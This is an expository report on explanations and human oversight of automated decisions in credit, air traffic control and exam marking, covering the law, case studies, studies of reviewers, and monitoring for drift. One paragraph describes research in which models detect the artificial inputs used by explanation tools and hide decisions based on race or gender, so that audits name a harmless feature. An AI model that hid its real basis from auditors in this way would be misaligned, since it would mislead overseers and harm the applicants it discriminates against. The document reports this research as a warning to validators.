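A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have led to a different decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations for automated decisions in 2017, partly because a company can give them without revealing its model. The software searches for the smallest change that works:

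minimise distance(x, x′) subject to p(x′) ≤ cut-off

Here x is the applicant's actual data, x′ is the altered version, and p is the predicted risk.

One of the applicants in the earlier scorecard example was overdrawn in three months and spent 30% of her income on debts. Her predicted risk was 7.5%, just above the cut-off of about 7%. With two overdrawn months, her risk would have been 6.5%, and the lender would have approved the loan. The lender would also have approved it with three overdrawn months if she had spent 25% of her income on debts, because her risk would have been 6.9%.

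Both explanations are true. Which change is "smaller" depends on how the developer weighs one overdrawn month against five percentage points of income. The applicant can't undo an overdraft and must wait for it to drop out of the twelve-month record, but she may be able to pay off some debt. If she uses up her savings to do so, another feature in a fuller model may get worse. The lender may also have changed its model or cut-off by the time she applies again.

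### The principal reasons in a US refusal letter

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, or to tell the applicant that she can ask for them. A lender can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary, in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. The lender must give a principal reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. If a loan officer reviews an application with a borderline score and refuses it, the reasons must come from both the scoring and the review.

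The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. Its notice can just say "length of residence", and the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help. Such a notice is more useful for contesting a decision than for getting a better one next time. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* connects these notices with recourse against decisions based on inaccurate data. An applicant who reads "length of residence" can check whether the lender has her address history right, but she won't learn how many years would have been enough.

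A lender can turn Shapley values into reasons by ranking the features that raised the risk, grouping related ones, and translating the top groups into standard phrases. Grouping can change the ranking. Suppose three features for mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late each add 1 point to the risk score, while high card balances add 2. Card balances rank first among single features, but late mortgage payments rank first once they are grouped, with a total of 3 points.

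A lender could also list the features in a counterfactual explanation as its reasons, but this is riskier. Suppose an old bankruptcy added 6 points to an applicant's risk and her card balances added 1, and lower balances would have been just enough for approval. A letter based on the smallest change would mention only the balances and leave out the bankruptcy, which was clearly a principal reason. Counterfactuals are safer as advice given in addition to the principal reasons.

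### The withdrawn circulars on AI refusals

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to AI. Under Circular 2022-03, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault, a lender could not excuse non-compliance by saying that its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on the agency's sample form if it was not the real one. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. In *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*, the lawyers Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) objected that the agency had gone beyond what the law required.

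The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents that it withdrew that day, without questioning their content, through *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). In that notice, the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*.

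The duty to give reasons did not come from the circulars, so it still applies without them. The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three principal changes, which concern disparate impact, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of the three concerns refusal notices. Lenders now have more room to argue about how specific a reason must be, but a lender that scored an applicant's profession and gave "income" as the reason for refusal would still have trouble showing that it had described the factor it scored.

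### The Apple Card investigation

Regulation B did little to help the customers who complained about the Apple Card in November 2019. A technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Customer service staff could not explain the difference. An Apple co-founder reported a similar gap between his terms and his wife's.

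The state's financial regulator, the New York State Department of Financial Services, investigated and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Its staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed complainants, and ran a regression analysis on nearly 400,000 New York applications to test whether women got worse results than men with similar credit characteristics. The department found that they did not, and found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit files, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

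The department also asked the bank to explain its decisions on the people who had complained. In each case the bank could identify the factors, such as credit score, debts, income and missed payments. The model was not opaque to the bank, at least at this level, but the bank had not explained the decisions to its customers. The department criticised this lack of transparency and a rule that made customers wait six months before appealing their credit terms. It noted that federal law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit but not for the size of a credit limit. Within days of the publicity, the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped the waiting period.

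The regression doesn't show that the card was fair overall, because it compares women and men with equivalent credit records. It can't detect unfairness in how they came to have those records, and the department itself warned that credit scores can perpetuate past discrimination. The report also omits the regression's coefficients, so outsiders can't check the result.

In June 2020, during the investigation, Apple and the bank launched a programme called Path to Apple Card for some applicants they had refused. It gave them steps to take, such as reducing card debt, and promised approval if they completed them. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card. The promise avoids one problem with counterfactual advice, which is that a later change in the model can make the customer's effort worthless.

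### What the EU's top court requires

European law gives people a stronger right to an explanation, though they have to ask for it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her too great a risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. It cited trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain data about her equal weight.

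An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that the company should disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and a list of other scores so that she could check the result. The Court of Justice instead held that, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a person subject to a fully automated decision can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough. An explanation is required even if the system is complex. The Court added that the Vienna court could accept an account of how much different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

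If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling disallows an Austrian provision that generally denied access if it would reveal a trade secret.

The expert had listed date of birth, address and sex among the data the company used. An explanation such as "You would have passed at another address" could be exactly what she needs to contest the decision, even though it is poor advice for someone who can't move. It would not prove that the company had described its model honestly. Her score seemed to contradict the refusal, and she would need an authority or court with access to the real calculation to find out why.

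### How reliable the explanations are

US and EU law both assume that a company can find out what drove its model's output. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods and found that they often identified different features as most important to the same prediction, including on German credit data. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had met such conflicting explanations in their own work. The data scientists had no principled way to resolve the conflicts and tended to use rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

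Two explanations can also differ because they use different baselines, even if neither contains an error. Suppose an applicant is assessed with the earlier scorecard, which adds 0.16 to z for each overdrawn month and 2 × the share of income spent on debts:

| | Overdrawn months | Share of income spent on debts |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 5 | 50% |
| Average of all applicants | 1 | 35% |
| Average of applicants who only just passed | 4 | 15% |

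Compared with all applicants, her overdrafts add 0.16 × 4 = 0.64 to z and her debts add 2 × 0.15 = 0.30, so overdrafts are the main reason. Compared with applicants who only just passed, her overdrafts add 0.16 and her debts 0.70, so debts are the main reason. For a weighted sum like this, these amounts are exactly the Shapley values of z. The CFPB's commentary allows either comparison. The letter would probably mention both factors in this case, but in a model with hundreds of features, the choice of comparison could affect which four reasons the applicant is given.

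The most relevant tests on credit models come from the nonprofit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) gave seven technology companies the same models to explain and also tried open-source tools. The models ranged from logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features, all trained on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. The researchers changed the features that each tool identified as reasons for a refusal, in the applicant's favour, and checked whether the predicted risk fell further than when they changed random or closely correlated features.

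Some tools passed, but others did no better than picking features at random. The gap between good and bad tools was wider for complex models. The good tools largely agreed, especially once the researchers grouped related features such as different lengths of mortgage arrears. No tool was best at every task. Because the credit bureau had masked some feature descriptions, the researchers could not test the last step, in which a lender translates features into the reasons an applicant reads.

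Identifying a fault did not always help to fix it. When the models built for the study produced racial disparities, removing the few features that tools identified as contributing most hardly improved fairness and made predictions noticeably worse. Automated searches for a fairer model worked better.

A validator also has to consider that a model may have been designed to mislead the tools used to explain it. Many of these tools feed a model artificial combinations of data and record how the output changes. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that detected such artificial cases and gave unbiased outputs for them, while deciding real cases by race or gender. The explanations often gave a harmless feature as the reason for the decisions. A bank that buys a model should therefore compare real outcomes between groups as well as read the supplier's explanations.

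The Financial Stability Institute, the part of the BIS that works with financial supervisors, published *Managing explanations* by Fernando Pérez-Cruz and colleagues in 2025. The paper notes that explanation techniques can be inaccurate and unstable, so it suggests that regulators might accept less explainable models that perform better, if banks manage the risks with other safeguards. For models that determine a bank's capital requirements, it suggests tighter limits, such as restricting the types of exposure covered.

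### Why an accurate reason may be bad advice

Blattner and colleagues could not confirm that the features their best tools identified actually cause default. A perfect explanation of the model would not settle this either. Suppose that unsteady income causes both overdrafts and defaults, and that overdrafts themselves do no harm:

| | People | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteady income, overdrawn | 160 | 32 |
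| Unsteady income, not overdrawn | 40 | 8 |
| Steady income, overdrawn | 80 | 2 |
| Steady income, not overdrawn | 720 | 18 |

A model that has only the overdraft records predicts a 14% risk for overdrawn people (34 out of 240) and 3% for everyone else (26 out of 760), so "You were overdrawn" is an accurate reason for a refusal. But people with unsteady incomes default 20% of the time, whether or not they are overdrawn.

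If a woman with an unsteady income borrows from her sister to stay out of her overdraft, her predicted risk of default falls from 14% to 3%, but her real risk stays at 20%. The lender then approves a loan that it should expect to lose money on, and she takes on a debt she may not be able to repay. The lender would need different evidence to find out which changes make people more likely to repay. It could, for instance, offer help with overdrafts to a random half of its customers and compare their later defaults with the others'. The refusal letter can still be correct, and it lets her check whether she was really overdrawn.

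### Interpretable models or proven reliability

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She reasoned that an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She also argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate, particularly when the data are meaningful measurements such as income. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to explain black-box credit models. Rudin's team instead submitted an interpretable model that, by the team's account, predicted about as well as the black boxes.

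The philosopher Alex John London took the opposite side that same year. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and that plausible theories have often misled doctors. He argued that careful tests of accuracy on a specific task can matter more than an explanation. He would accept an opaque system only for the task on which it had proved reliable.

Other writers, including John Zerilli and colleagues in 2019, reply that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. An older experiment supports this argument. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. A loan officer may likewise give a sincere but wrong explanation. The comparison doesn't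 excuse an opaque model, though. An investigator can run a model again with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a loan officer's past decision, and a flaw in a model affects every applicant instead of one officer's customers.

For loans, Rudin's argument is stronger than London's. The features are meaningful, and if boosted trees are barely more accurate, a lender can use a scorecard and give exact reasons. Her argument weakens if the complex model lets a lender safely approve people with little credit history, because explaining a refusal does little for someone who would have repaid. London's condition is hard to meet because lenders seldom learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. Even proven reliability would not help an applicant whose data is wrong.

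An essay mark is harder for both of them. The most interpretable marking program counts words and commas, so students who know the rule can pad their essays. Proven reliability here mostly means agreement with human markers, who may share the same bias. The comparison with people is strongest here, because markers disagree with each other and may justify a mark only after choosing it. A student needs a reason that refers to the marking scheme and to passages in her essay, such as "the second paragraph gives no evidence for its claim". Another marker can check that reason against the essay without knowing how the first mark was reached, whether a person or a language model gave it.

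London's view fits a route change best. An air traffic service can compare thousands of traffic forecasts with what radar later recorded, and a traffic manager gains little from seeing the weights of a forecasting model. She does need to see the storm track and the time of the last weather update, so that she can notice when a recommendation rests on old data. Only tests with traffic managers can show whether more explanation would improve her decisions. Airlines, by contrast, want to know whether the service shares out delays fairly. An airline can check its own place in Europe's queue for take-off slots, which it could not do from a record of accurate forecasts.

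## Whether human review catches errors

A traffic manager can reject a recommendation based on old weather data if she notices that the data is old and has the authority to overrule the system. Deployers in all three sectors offer this kind of review as a safeguard. The FAA, for example, leaves the final decision on SMART's recommendations to local managers. But reviewers also make mistakes, and sometimes they make decisions worse.

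### What a reviewer needs

If a lender's software mistakes a transfer for a missed payment, a loan officer who sees only the score and the reasons for it will see a missed payment too. To find the mistake, she needs independent information, in this case the bank statements. She also needs enough time to read them, the skill to recognise a transfer, and the authority to approve the loan.

Even then, she may not override the score if doing so could get her into trouble. If her manager asks about every override that ends in default but never about a reliable customer she refused, following the score is safest for her.

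US bank examiners may look at similar conditions. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC's framework considers whether staff have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. The law firm warns that just naming a reviewer may not be enough. An analyst who watches an agent release payments can't correct much once the money has left the bank.

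### When review adds errors

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong ones, which leaves 30. She also overturns 4% of the 950 right ones, which adds 38 errors. The total is now 68 errors, compared with 50 without her review.

In general form:

errors after review = N × [e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w]

Here N is the number of recommendations, e is the share that are wrong, c is the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of right ones that she overturns. Review reduces errors only if e × c is larger than (1 − e) × w. In this example, she would have to overturn fewer than 2.1% of the right recommendations for review to reduce errors.

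The same reviewer would improve a less accurate system. If 200 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, she would miss 120 of those errors and introduce 32 new ones, for a total of 152. With an accurate system, she has few errors to correct and many correct recommendations that she could wrongly change.

Counting errors this way treats them all as equally harmful. If the 20 errors she corrected were frauds that the software had missed, and the 38 she added were honest payments held for an hour, the bank might still want her to review. It would need both numbers to decide.

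### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

The 40% in this example is invented, but there are reasons to expect reviewers to miss many errors. One is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or rely on the lack of an alert, even when other available evidence contradicts it. A loan officer might approve a loan on the software's advice despite a court judgment in the file. A controller might overlook two converging aircraft because her conflict tool hasn't marked them. A closely related problem is complacency, where people check a system less carefully once it has been right for a long time.

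Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulator. In one experiment, a reliable aid for detecting conflicts improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In another, the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers detected a particular conflict better without it. An imperfect aid can therefore make trained people worse at something they can do alone.

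This finding comes from one conflict in a simulation of "Free Flight", a proposed system in which pilots would choose their own routes and share responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. Controllers who give every instruction themselves may keep a better mental picture of the traffic, so the effect could be smaller in today's airspace.

Rare failures are especially hard to catch. The National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) listed monitoring for unexpected events first among controllers' weak points. If a tool misses one conflict in 1,000 and a controller handles ten conflicts a shift, she will work about 100 shifts between misses, and the tool will seem trustworthy throughout. Steady performance makes this worse. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that students monitoring an automated system caught far more of its failures when its reliability varied than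 when it stayed constant.

Reviewers can also lose the skills they need. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures. *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper by Joanna Williamson that Ofqual published in January 2026, lists loss of expertise among the risks if people do less marking. An exam board that replaced most of its markers might later have too few people who could tell when the software was wrong.

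### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Reviewers can also be too ready to disagree. In 2014 Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst reported an experiment in which 16 air traffic controllers solved simulated conflicts by hand, then later saw the same conflicts with advice they believed came from a machine. Some of this advice was based on the controller's own earlier solutions, and some on a colleague's different but acceptable ones. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', but still rejected their own 25% of the time.

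In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested three explanations on 14 Swedish controllers, including the obvious one, that controllers distrust machines. In the first week, each controller solved the same conflict four times, mixed in with other scenarios so that they wouldn't recognise it. Two weeks later, they saw it again with advice they could accept or reject.

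Five experienced controllers took part in the test for distrust. Before each run, the researchers told them that the advice came from either another controller or automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice, so there were too few rejections to compare the two sources. In a questionnaire, they rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer and more efficient, although the solutions were identical. Two participants admitted accepting advice they disagreed with. One reported having "no reason to distrust" the suggestions.

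The other nine participants were trainees, who tested whether a more detailed display would help. They accepted 14 of 18 suggestions that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They said the more detailed display made the reasons for a suggestion much easier to understand, but it did not change how often they accepted suggestions.

The third explanation is that controllers do not always solve the same conflict in the same way. Under one definition, which classified solutions by whether the controller steered an aircraft in front of the other or behind it, three of the 14 controllers chose each option twice. Suppose a controller uses her favourite solution three times out of four. If she chose afresh when the machine suggested it, she would reject it 25% of the time without any distrust of machines. Westin and colleagues thought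 this kind of variation could account for the original result, but they could not rule out the other explanations.

MAHALO, a later European research project, used machine learning to generate the advice. It compared personalised advice with advice based on a group of controllers or on an optimising program, and varied how much explanation the display gave. In simulations with more than 30 Italian and Swedish controllers, neither personalisation nor fuller explanation consistently made them more willing to accept the advice.

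A deployer therefore can't assume that a rejected recommendation was wrong, or that the controller agreed with an accepted one. Personalised advice can also weaken human review, because software that has learned a controller's habits may repeat her mistakes, and she is the person least likely to notice them.

### The collision over Überlingen

People need to know which instruction to follow when a person and a machine contradict each other. On the night of the Überlingen collision, 1 July 2002, a single controller in Zurich was working at two screens while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled his main telephone line and the conflict warnings on his screen. He noticed late that a Russian passenger jet and a cargo aircraft were converging at the same altitude. About 43 seconds before the collision, he told the Russian crew to descend.

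Seven seconds later, TCAS ordered the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew did so, but the controller again told the Russian crew to descend, and they kept descending too. Controllers in Karlsruhe had seen the danger on their own radar but couldn't reach Zurich by telephone.

The controller lacked most of what a reviewer needs. He did not know what instructions TCAS had issued, his radar picture was several seconds old, and he had no time to compare the options. The two TCAS units, by contrast, had exchanged signals so that their instructions would not conflict.

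German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, clarified that a TCAS order takes priority over the controller's instructions, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports a TCAS order, the controller must stop directing that aircraft's movements until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

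The rule takes a decision away from the controller because, in the last seconds, the machine has better information and nobody has time to check it. In lending the reverse is often true, because a loan officer may have days to decide and may know something about the applicant that the score leaves out.

### Loan officers and credit scores

Loan officers don't always use their discretion to add such knowledge. Martin Brown and colleagues studied how officers at Swiss banks adjusted the computed credit ratings of small businesses. The officers reversed about one in five changes to these ratings, including both improvements and falls, and their adjustments did little to predict which loans would go bad. The researchers concluded that the officers were mainly protecting customers from sudden changes in their loan terms, which may be good for long-standing customers but does not correct errors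 in the ratings.

Officers can also influence a score by changing the inputs. Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl examined about 240,000 loan applications at a large European bank where the decision depended on the score and officers had an incentive to lend more. If an application failed at first, officers often changed the inputs and ran the score again. Loans that had needed more attempts were more likely to default. The officers had time, skill and access to the customer, but their incentive to lend meant they were not independent.

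Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams compared people with software more directly. In a randomised experiment with 140,000 applications for car loans, loans underwritten by software earned 10.2% more profit than loans underwritten by people, and defaults were 6.8% less common. The experiment covered only one type of lending, and higher profit for the lender doesn't show that applicants were treated fairly. Either software or a person made the whole decision, so the experiment also doesn't show how well people would correct the software's mistakes.

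### Teachers and AI marks

A teacher who sees an AI's mark first may move her own mark towards it without realising. Suppose she would have given an essay 70, but the AI gives it 58 and she settles on 64. Her school would record that she raised the AI's mark by 6, but half of the AI's error would remain.

Research on human marking suggests that seeing an earlier mark can influence a reviewer. In 1979 Roger Murphy compared examiners' re-marking of exam scripts with the original marks visible and with those marks removed. The new marks were closer to the originals when examiners could see them. Texas avoids this problem by hiding the software's score from the people who mark cases the software is uncertain about.

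England does not require teachers to decide on a coursework mark before seeing the AI's. Under *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), from the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the UK's largest exam boards, schools may let teachers use AI to help mark coursework, but the AI can't be the only marker. A person must review all of the work "in its entirety", decide what mark it deserves whatever the AI suggests, and remain responsible for that mark.

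The rule caused a public argument in November 2026, after the Mail on Sunday reported it as new, although it was already in JCQ's guidance of April 2025. *ब्रिटेन में गजब का नियम* (2026), a report on the dispute in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, describes the objections of Will van Reyk, director of innovation at St Paul's School in London, which bans AI marking. He said that teachers had no training in this use of AI and could choose any chatbot, and that there was no evidence that general chatbots could mark coursework. He saw the rule as permission to use AI, with human oversight of the result as a minor condition. He also asked how teachers who use AI could tell students not to.

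JCQ replied that its guidance agreed with the regulator's position and did not allow AI to be the sole or main means of marking. The Department for Education said AI could reduce teachers' workload but should not replace their professional judgement. Ofqual (2026) had already called AI "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking" but promising for training markers and checking their work. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* points out that Ofqual's rules define an assessor as a person.

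A teacher who fully follows the rule decides every mark herself, so the defenders are right in principle, but she saves little time, and saving time is the main attraction of using AI. *Using AI with confidence*, a guide from the awarding body NCFE for teachers who mark their students' work, lists reducing workload as one of its aims. A teacher with 30 pieces of coursework that each take 20 minutes to mark needs 10 hours. If AI cuts this to 3 hours, she has 6 minutes for each piece and is probably no longer reading all of it carefully. Williamson acknowledges the same difficulty for exam boards and leaves open how much human involvement would be enough.

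Exam boards also check a sample of the coursework that schools mark, which could reveal a teacher whose marks are consistently too high or low. But the moderators normally see the teacher's marks, so their own marks may shift towards the teacher's, just as the teacher's shifted towards the AI's.

### Can oversight excuse a flawed system?

The legal scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that requirements for human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies on government use of algorithms and compared the oversight they required with research on what people can do. He concluded that people generally could not perform this oversight. The requirements could then legitimise a flawed system, because a government could answer criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. That person might also take the blame for the failures of a system somebody else had chosen.

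Ravindran argues in *AI in Assessment* that adding a reviewer at the end of an automated marking process can create a false sense of assurance. Courts don't always accept a nominal reviewer either. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's top court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

Reviewing individual cases is also the wrong way to fix some faults. The main objection to the formula England used to grade students in 2020 was that a school's past results helped determine its students' grades. A reviewer could have confirmed that the software had calculated a student's B correctly, but could have corrected this fault only by rejecting the whole method.

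Green proposed that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review both before the agency could go ahead. He did not want governments simply to remove people from decisions.

### How to design review that works

Defenders of human review answer that much of its poor record comes from poor design. Reviewers could, for example, record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Daniel Paravisini and Antoinette Schoar ran a randomised trial with the committees that approve small business loans at a Colombian bank. Committee members worked harder and settled more applications when they had a credit score, and also when they expected to see one only after reaching a provisional decision. Knowing that a score would follow seems to have encouraged them to use the information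 they already had. Because this approach makes the reviewer do the whole job herself, a deployer might require it only for a random sample and the most serious cases.

A deployer can also insert errors and measure how many its reviewers catch. Exam boards in England already put scripts with agreed marks into markers' online queues. If a bank seeds 50 wrong recommendations and its analysts catch 20, their estimated catch rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 200 seeded errors, the margin falls to about 7 points. Seeding works only for the kinds of error that somebody thinks of inserting, and the bank has to correct any seeded error its analysts miss before it affects a customer. An air traffic service can't put false conflicts on a live display, so it has to test its controllers in a simulator.

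Override rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. These two reviewers have the same rate:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected, out of 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Right recommendations overturned, out of 950 | 38 | 18 |
| Total overrides | 58 | 58 |
| Errors after review | 68 | 28 |

An override rate near zero should prompt a check, because it could mean either that the reviewer accepts whatever the system decides or that the system is very good. To tell which, the deployer has to find out which overrides were right. A lender can do this only for overrides that grant a loan, since it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

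Limits on caseload give reviewers time to use their skill. An analyst who has to check 300 alerts in a seven-and-a-half-hour day can spend 90 seconds on each. If a proper check takes 6 minutes, she can do only 75, so the bank needs four analysts to check all 300. Otherwise it has to raise the alert threshold and accept missing more fraud.

These measures meet only part of Green's objection, because he also wants evidence that review works before anyone relies on it. They also use up much of the time and money that automation was supposed to save, so deployers have a reason to drop them once a system is running. A single teacher with 30 pieces of coursework can't learn much from seeded errors or override rates, but she can mark each piece first, then compare her mark with the AI's and reread the work where they differ widely. This is close to the checking role that Ofqual considers promising,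 although it would add to her workload.

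## Monitoring, suppliers and fallback after deployment

A reviewer who checks one case at a time may not notice that a whole system has become less accurate. Applicants and the economy change and suppliers update their software, but a model that passed its tests two years ago still applies the patterns it learned then. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in how they relate to the outcome, that can make a model less accurate. A deployer can detect drift only if it keeps measuring the system in use. The deployer also needs a way to keep working when the system stops.

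### What a deployer knows at once, and what it learns later

| System | Known the same day | Known later |
|---|---|---|
| Loan scoring | Applicants' data, scores, refusals, overrides | First missed payments after a few months; defaults after a year or more; for refused applicants, usually nothing |
| Arrival forecasts | Weather and traffic data, forecasts, rejected recommendations | Actual landing times, within hours |
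| Essay scoring | Marks, number of zeros, essays sent to a person | Marks from human checks, within days or weeks |
| Dropout warnings | Student data, risk labels | Graduation, more than four years after an 8th-grade score |

Suppose a lender makes 2,000 loans a month and counts defaults over the first year of each loan. By the time it has the full result for January's loans, it has made about 24,000 more. First missed payments give an earlier warning, though many borrowers who miss a payment catch up.

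Banks therefore also compare the scores of current applicants with those of an earlier sample, usually the one the developers used to build the model. The most common measure is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

Here e is the expected share of applicants in a score band, a is the actual share, and the sum runs over all the bands. Suppose the model originally put half of the applicants in a low-risk band and half in a high-risk band, and the split is now 60/40:

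(0.6 − 0.5) × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.5) + (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.018 + 0.022 ≈ 0.04

Both terms are positive, so a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another. Many lenders treat values below 0.1 as stable and investigate values above 0.25. Two bands that started out equal would have to shift to about 74/26 to exceed 0.25.

These thresholds do not depend on the number of applicants. Even if nothing has changed, random variation gives an average index of roughly (number of bands − 1) ÷ (number of applicants), provided the original sample was large. With ten bands and 100 applicants, that is 0.09. A small lender may therefore investigate a change that is due to chance, while a large one may dismiss a real shift because the index is only 0.04.

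### Stable scores and rising defaults

Stability measures let a bank partly check a scorecard before it knows who has defaulted. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) also lists what these measures miss, including anything outside the scorecard. For example, a lender's debt-collection scores may look stable while inflation or higher interest rates make it harder for the same people to pay.

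Suppose every borrower's rent has gone up, but rent is not one of the model's features:

| | Share of borrowers | Default rate when built | Default rate now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk band | 50% | 2% | 3% |
| High-risk band | 50% | 6% | 9% |
| All borrowers | 100% | 4% | 6% |

The index is zero because the shares have not changed, yet defaults have risen by half. With the profit figures from the earlier examples, the average loan in the high-risk band used to earn the lender £42 and now loses it £87. The relation between inputs and outcome has changed, which no measure based on inputs alone can detect.

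The index can also rise when the model is working well. An advertising campaign might bring in many younger applicants whom the model scores correctly. Or a credit bureau might start to record missed payments differently, which would change the scores even though the kind of applicant has not changed. Someone has to find out why the index rose before deciding whether to retrain the model.

Override rates can help a lender spot problems early. If loan officers start refusing self-employed builders whom the model approves, they may have noticed a downturn that won't appear in the default figures for a year. Or they may just have become more cautious, so the lender has to ask them why.

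### Who reports faults, and to whom

Aviation has the most organised system for reporting faults that nobody thought to measure. EU law requires pilots, controllers and engineers to report certain occurrences, including losses of separation, within 72 hours, and the UK kept these rules after it left the EU. Confidential schemes collect reports that people might not want to make to their employer. NASA has run one in the United States since 1976 and removes names before it shares the reports. Separate bodies investigate accidents and serious incidents to prevent them from happening again, without assigning blame.

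Banks report mainly to their supervisors, who seldom publish the details, so other banks learn less from each case. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a bank must give first notice of a major IT incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. US banks have 36 hours to notify their regulator of a serious computer incident. These rules are about outages and security breaches. A credit model that rejects too many reliable applicants interrupts no service, so it may never count as an incident. The National Law Review's summary of the OCC's new framework says an AI agent could change account records or send customers wrong information without any intrusion for security staff to detect, and recommends separate procedures for such cases.

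Monitoring in education relies largely on complaints. Exam boards in England must tell Ofqual about events that could harm students, but schools generally have no such duty for software they choose themselves. Complaints give a one-sided picture. *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (Longview News-Journal) reports that about a third of the Texas tests the district sent for rescoring came back with higher scores. The district had reason to choose tests whose scores looked too low, so this doesn't mean that a third of all scores in Texas were wrong. A court ruled against district leaders who had questioned the automated scoring. The rescoring figures did not persuade the chief justice, who wrote that the answers "do not lend themselves to precise scores".

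### The Massachusetts essay scores of 2025

Massachusetts also uses software to score the essays in its state tests, known as MCAS, and in summer 2025 the software scored about 1,400 of 750,000 essays wrongly. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report, the state had sent districts preliminary results so that they could report problems. In mid-July, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that the scores did not fit the essays and told the principal and district leaders. An assistant superintendent reread three of the essays. The software's scores for two of them were off by one and two points, and it had given zero to the third, which she scored 6 out of 7.

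The state's testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated the fault and had the affected essays rescored. Staff also rechecked the distribution of scores in randomly selected batches. The state said it had resolved the problem in early August, before families normally receive full reports in the autumn.

The number of wrongly scored essays is a safer figure than the number of students affected, which is unclear. The state said the error affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, or 145 to 290 students in total. But 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district, so each of those students would need to have had at least about five wrongly scored essays on average.

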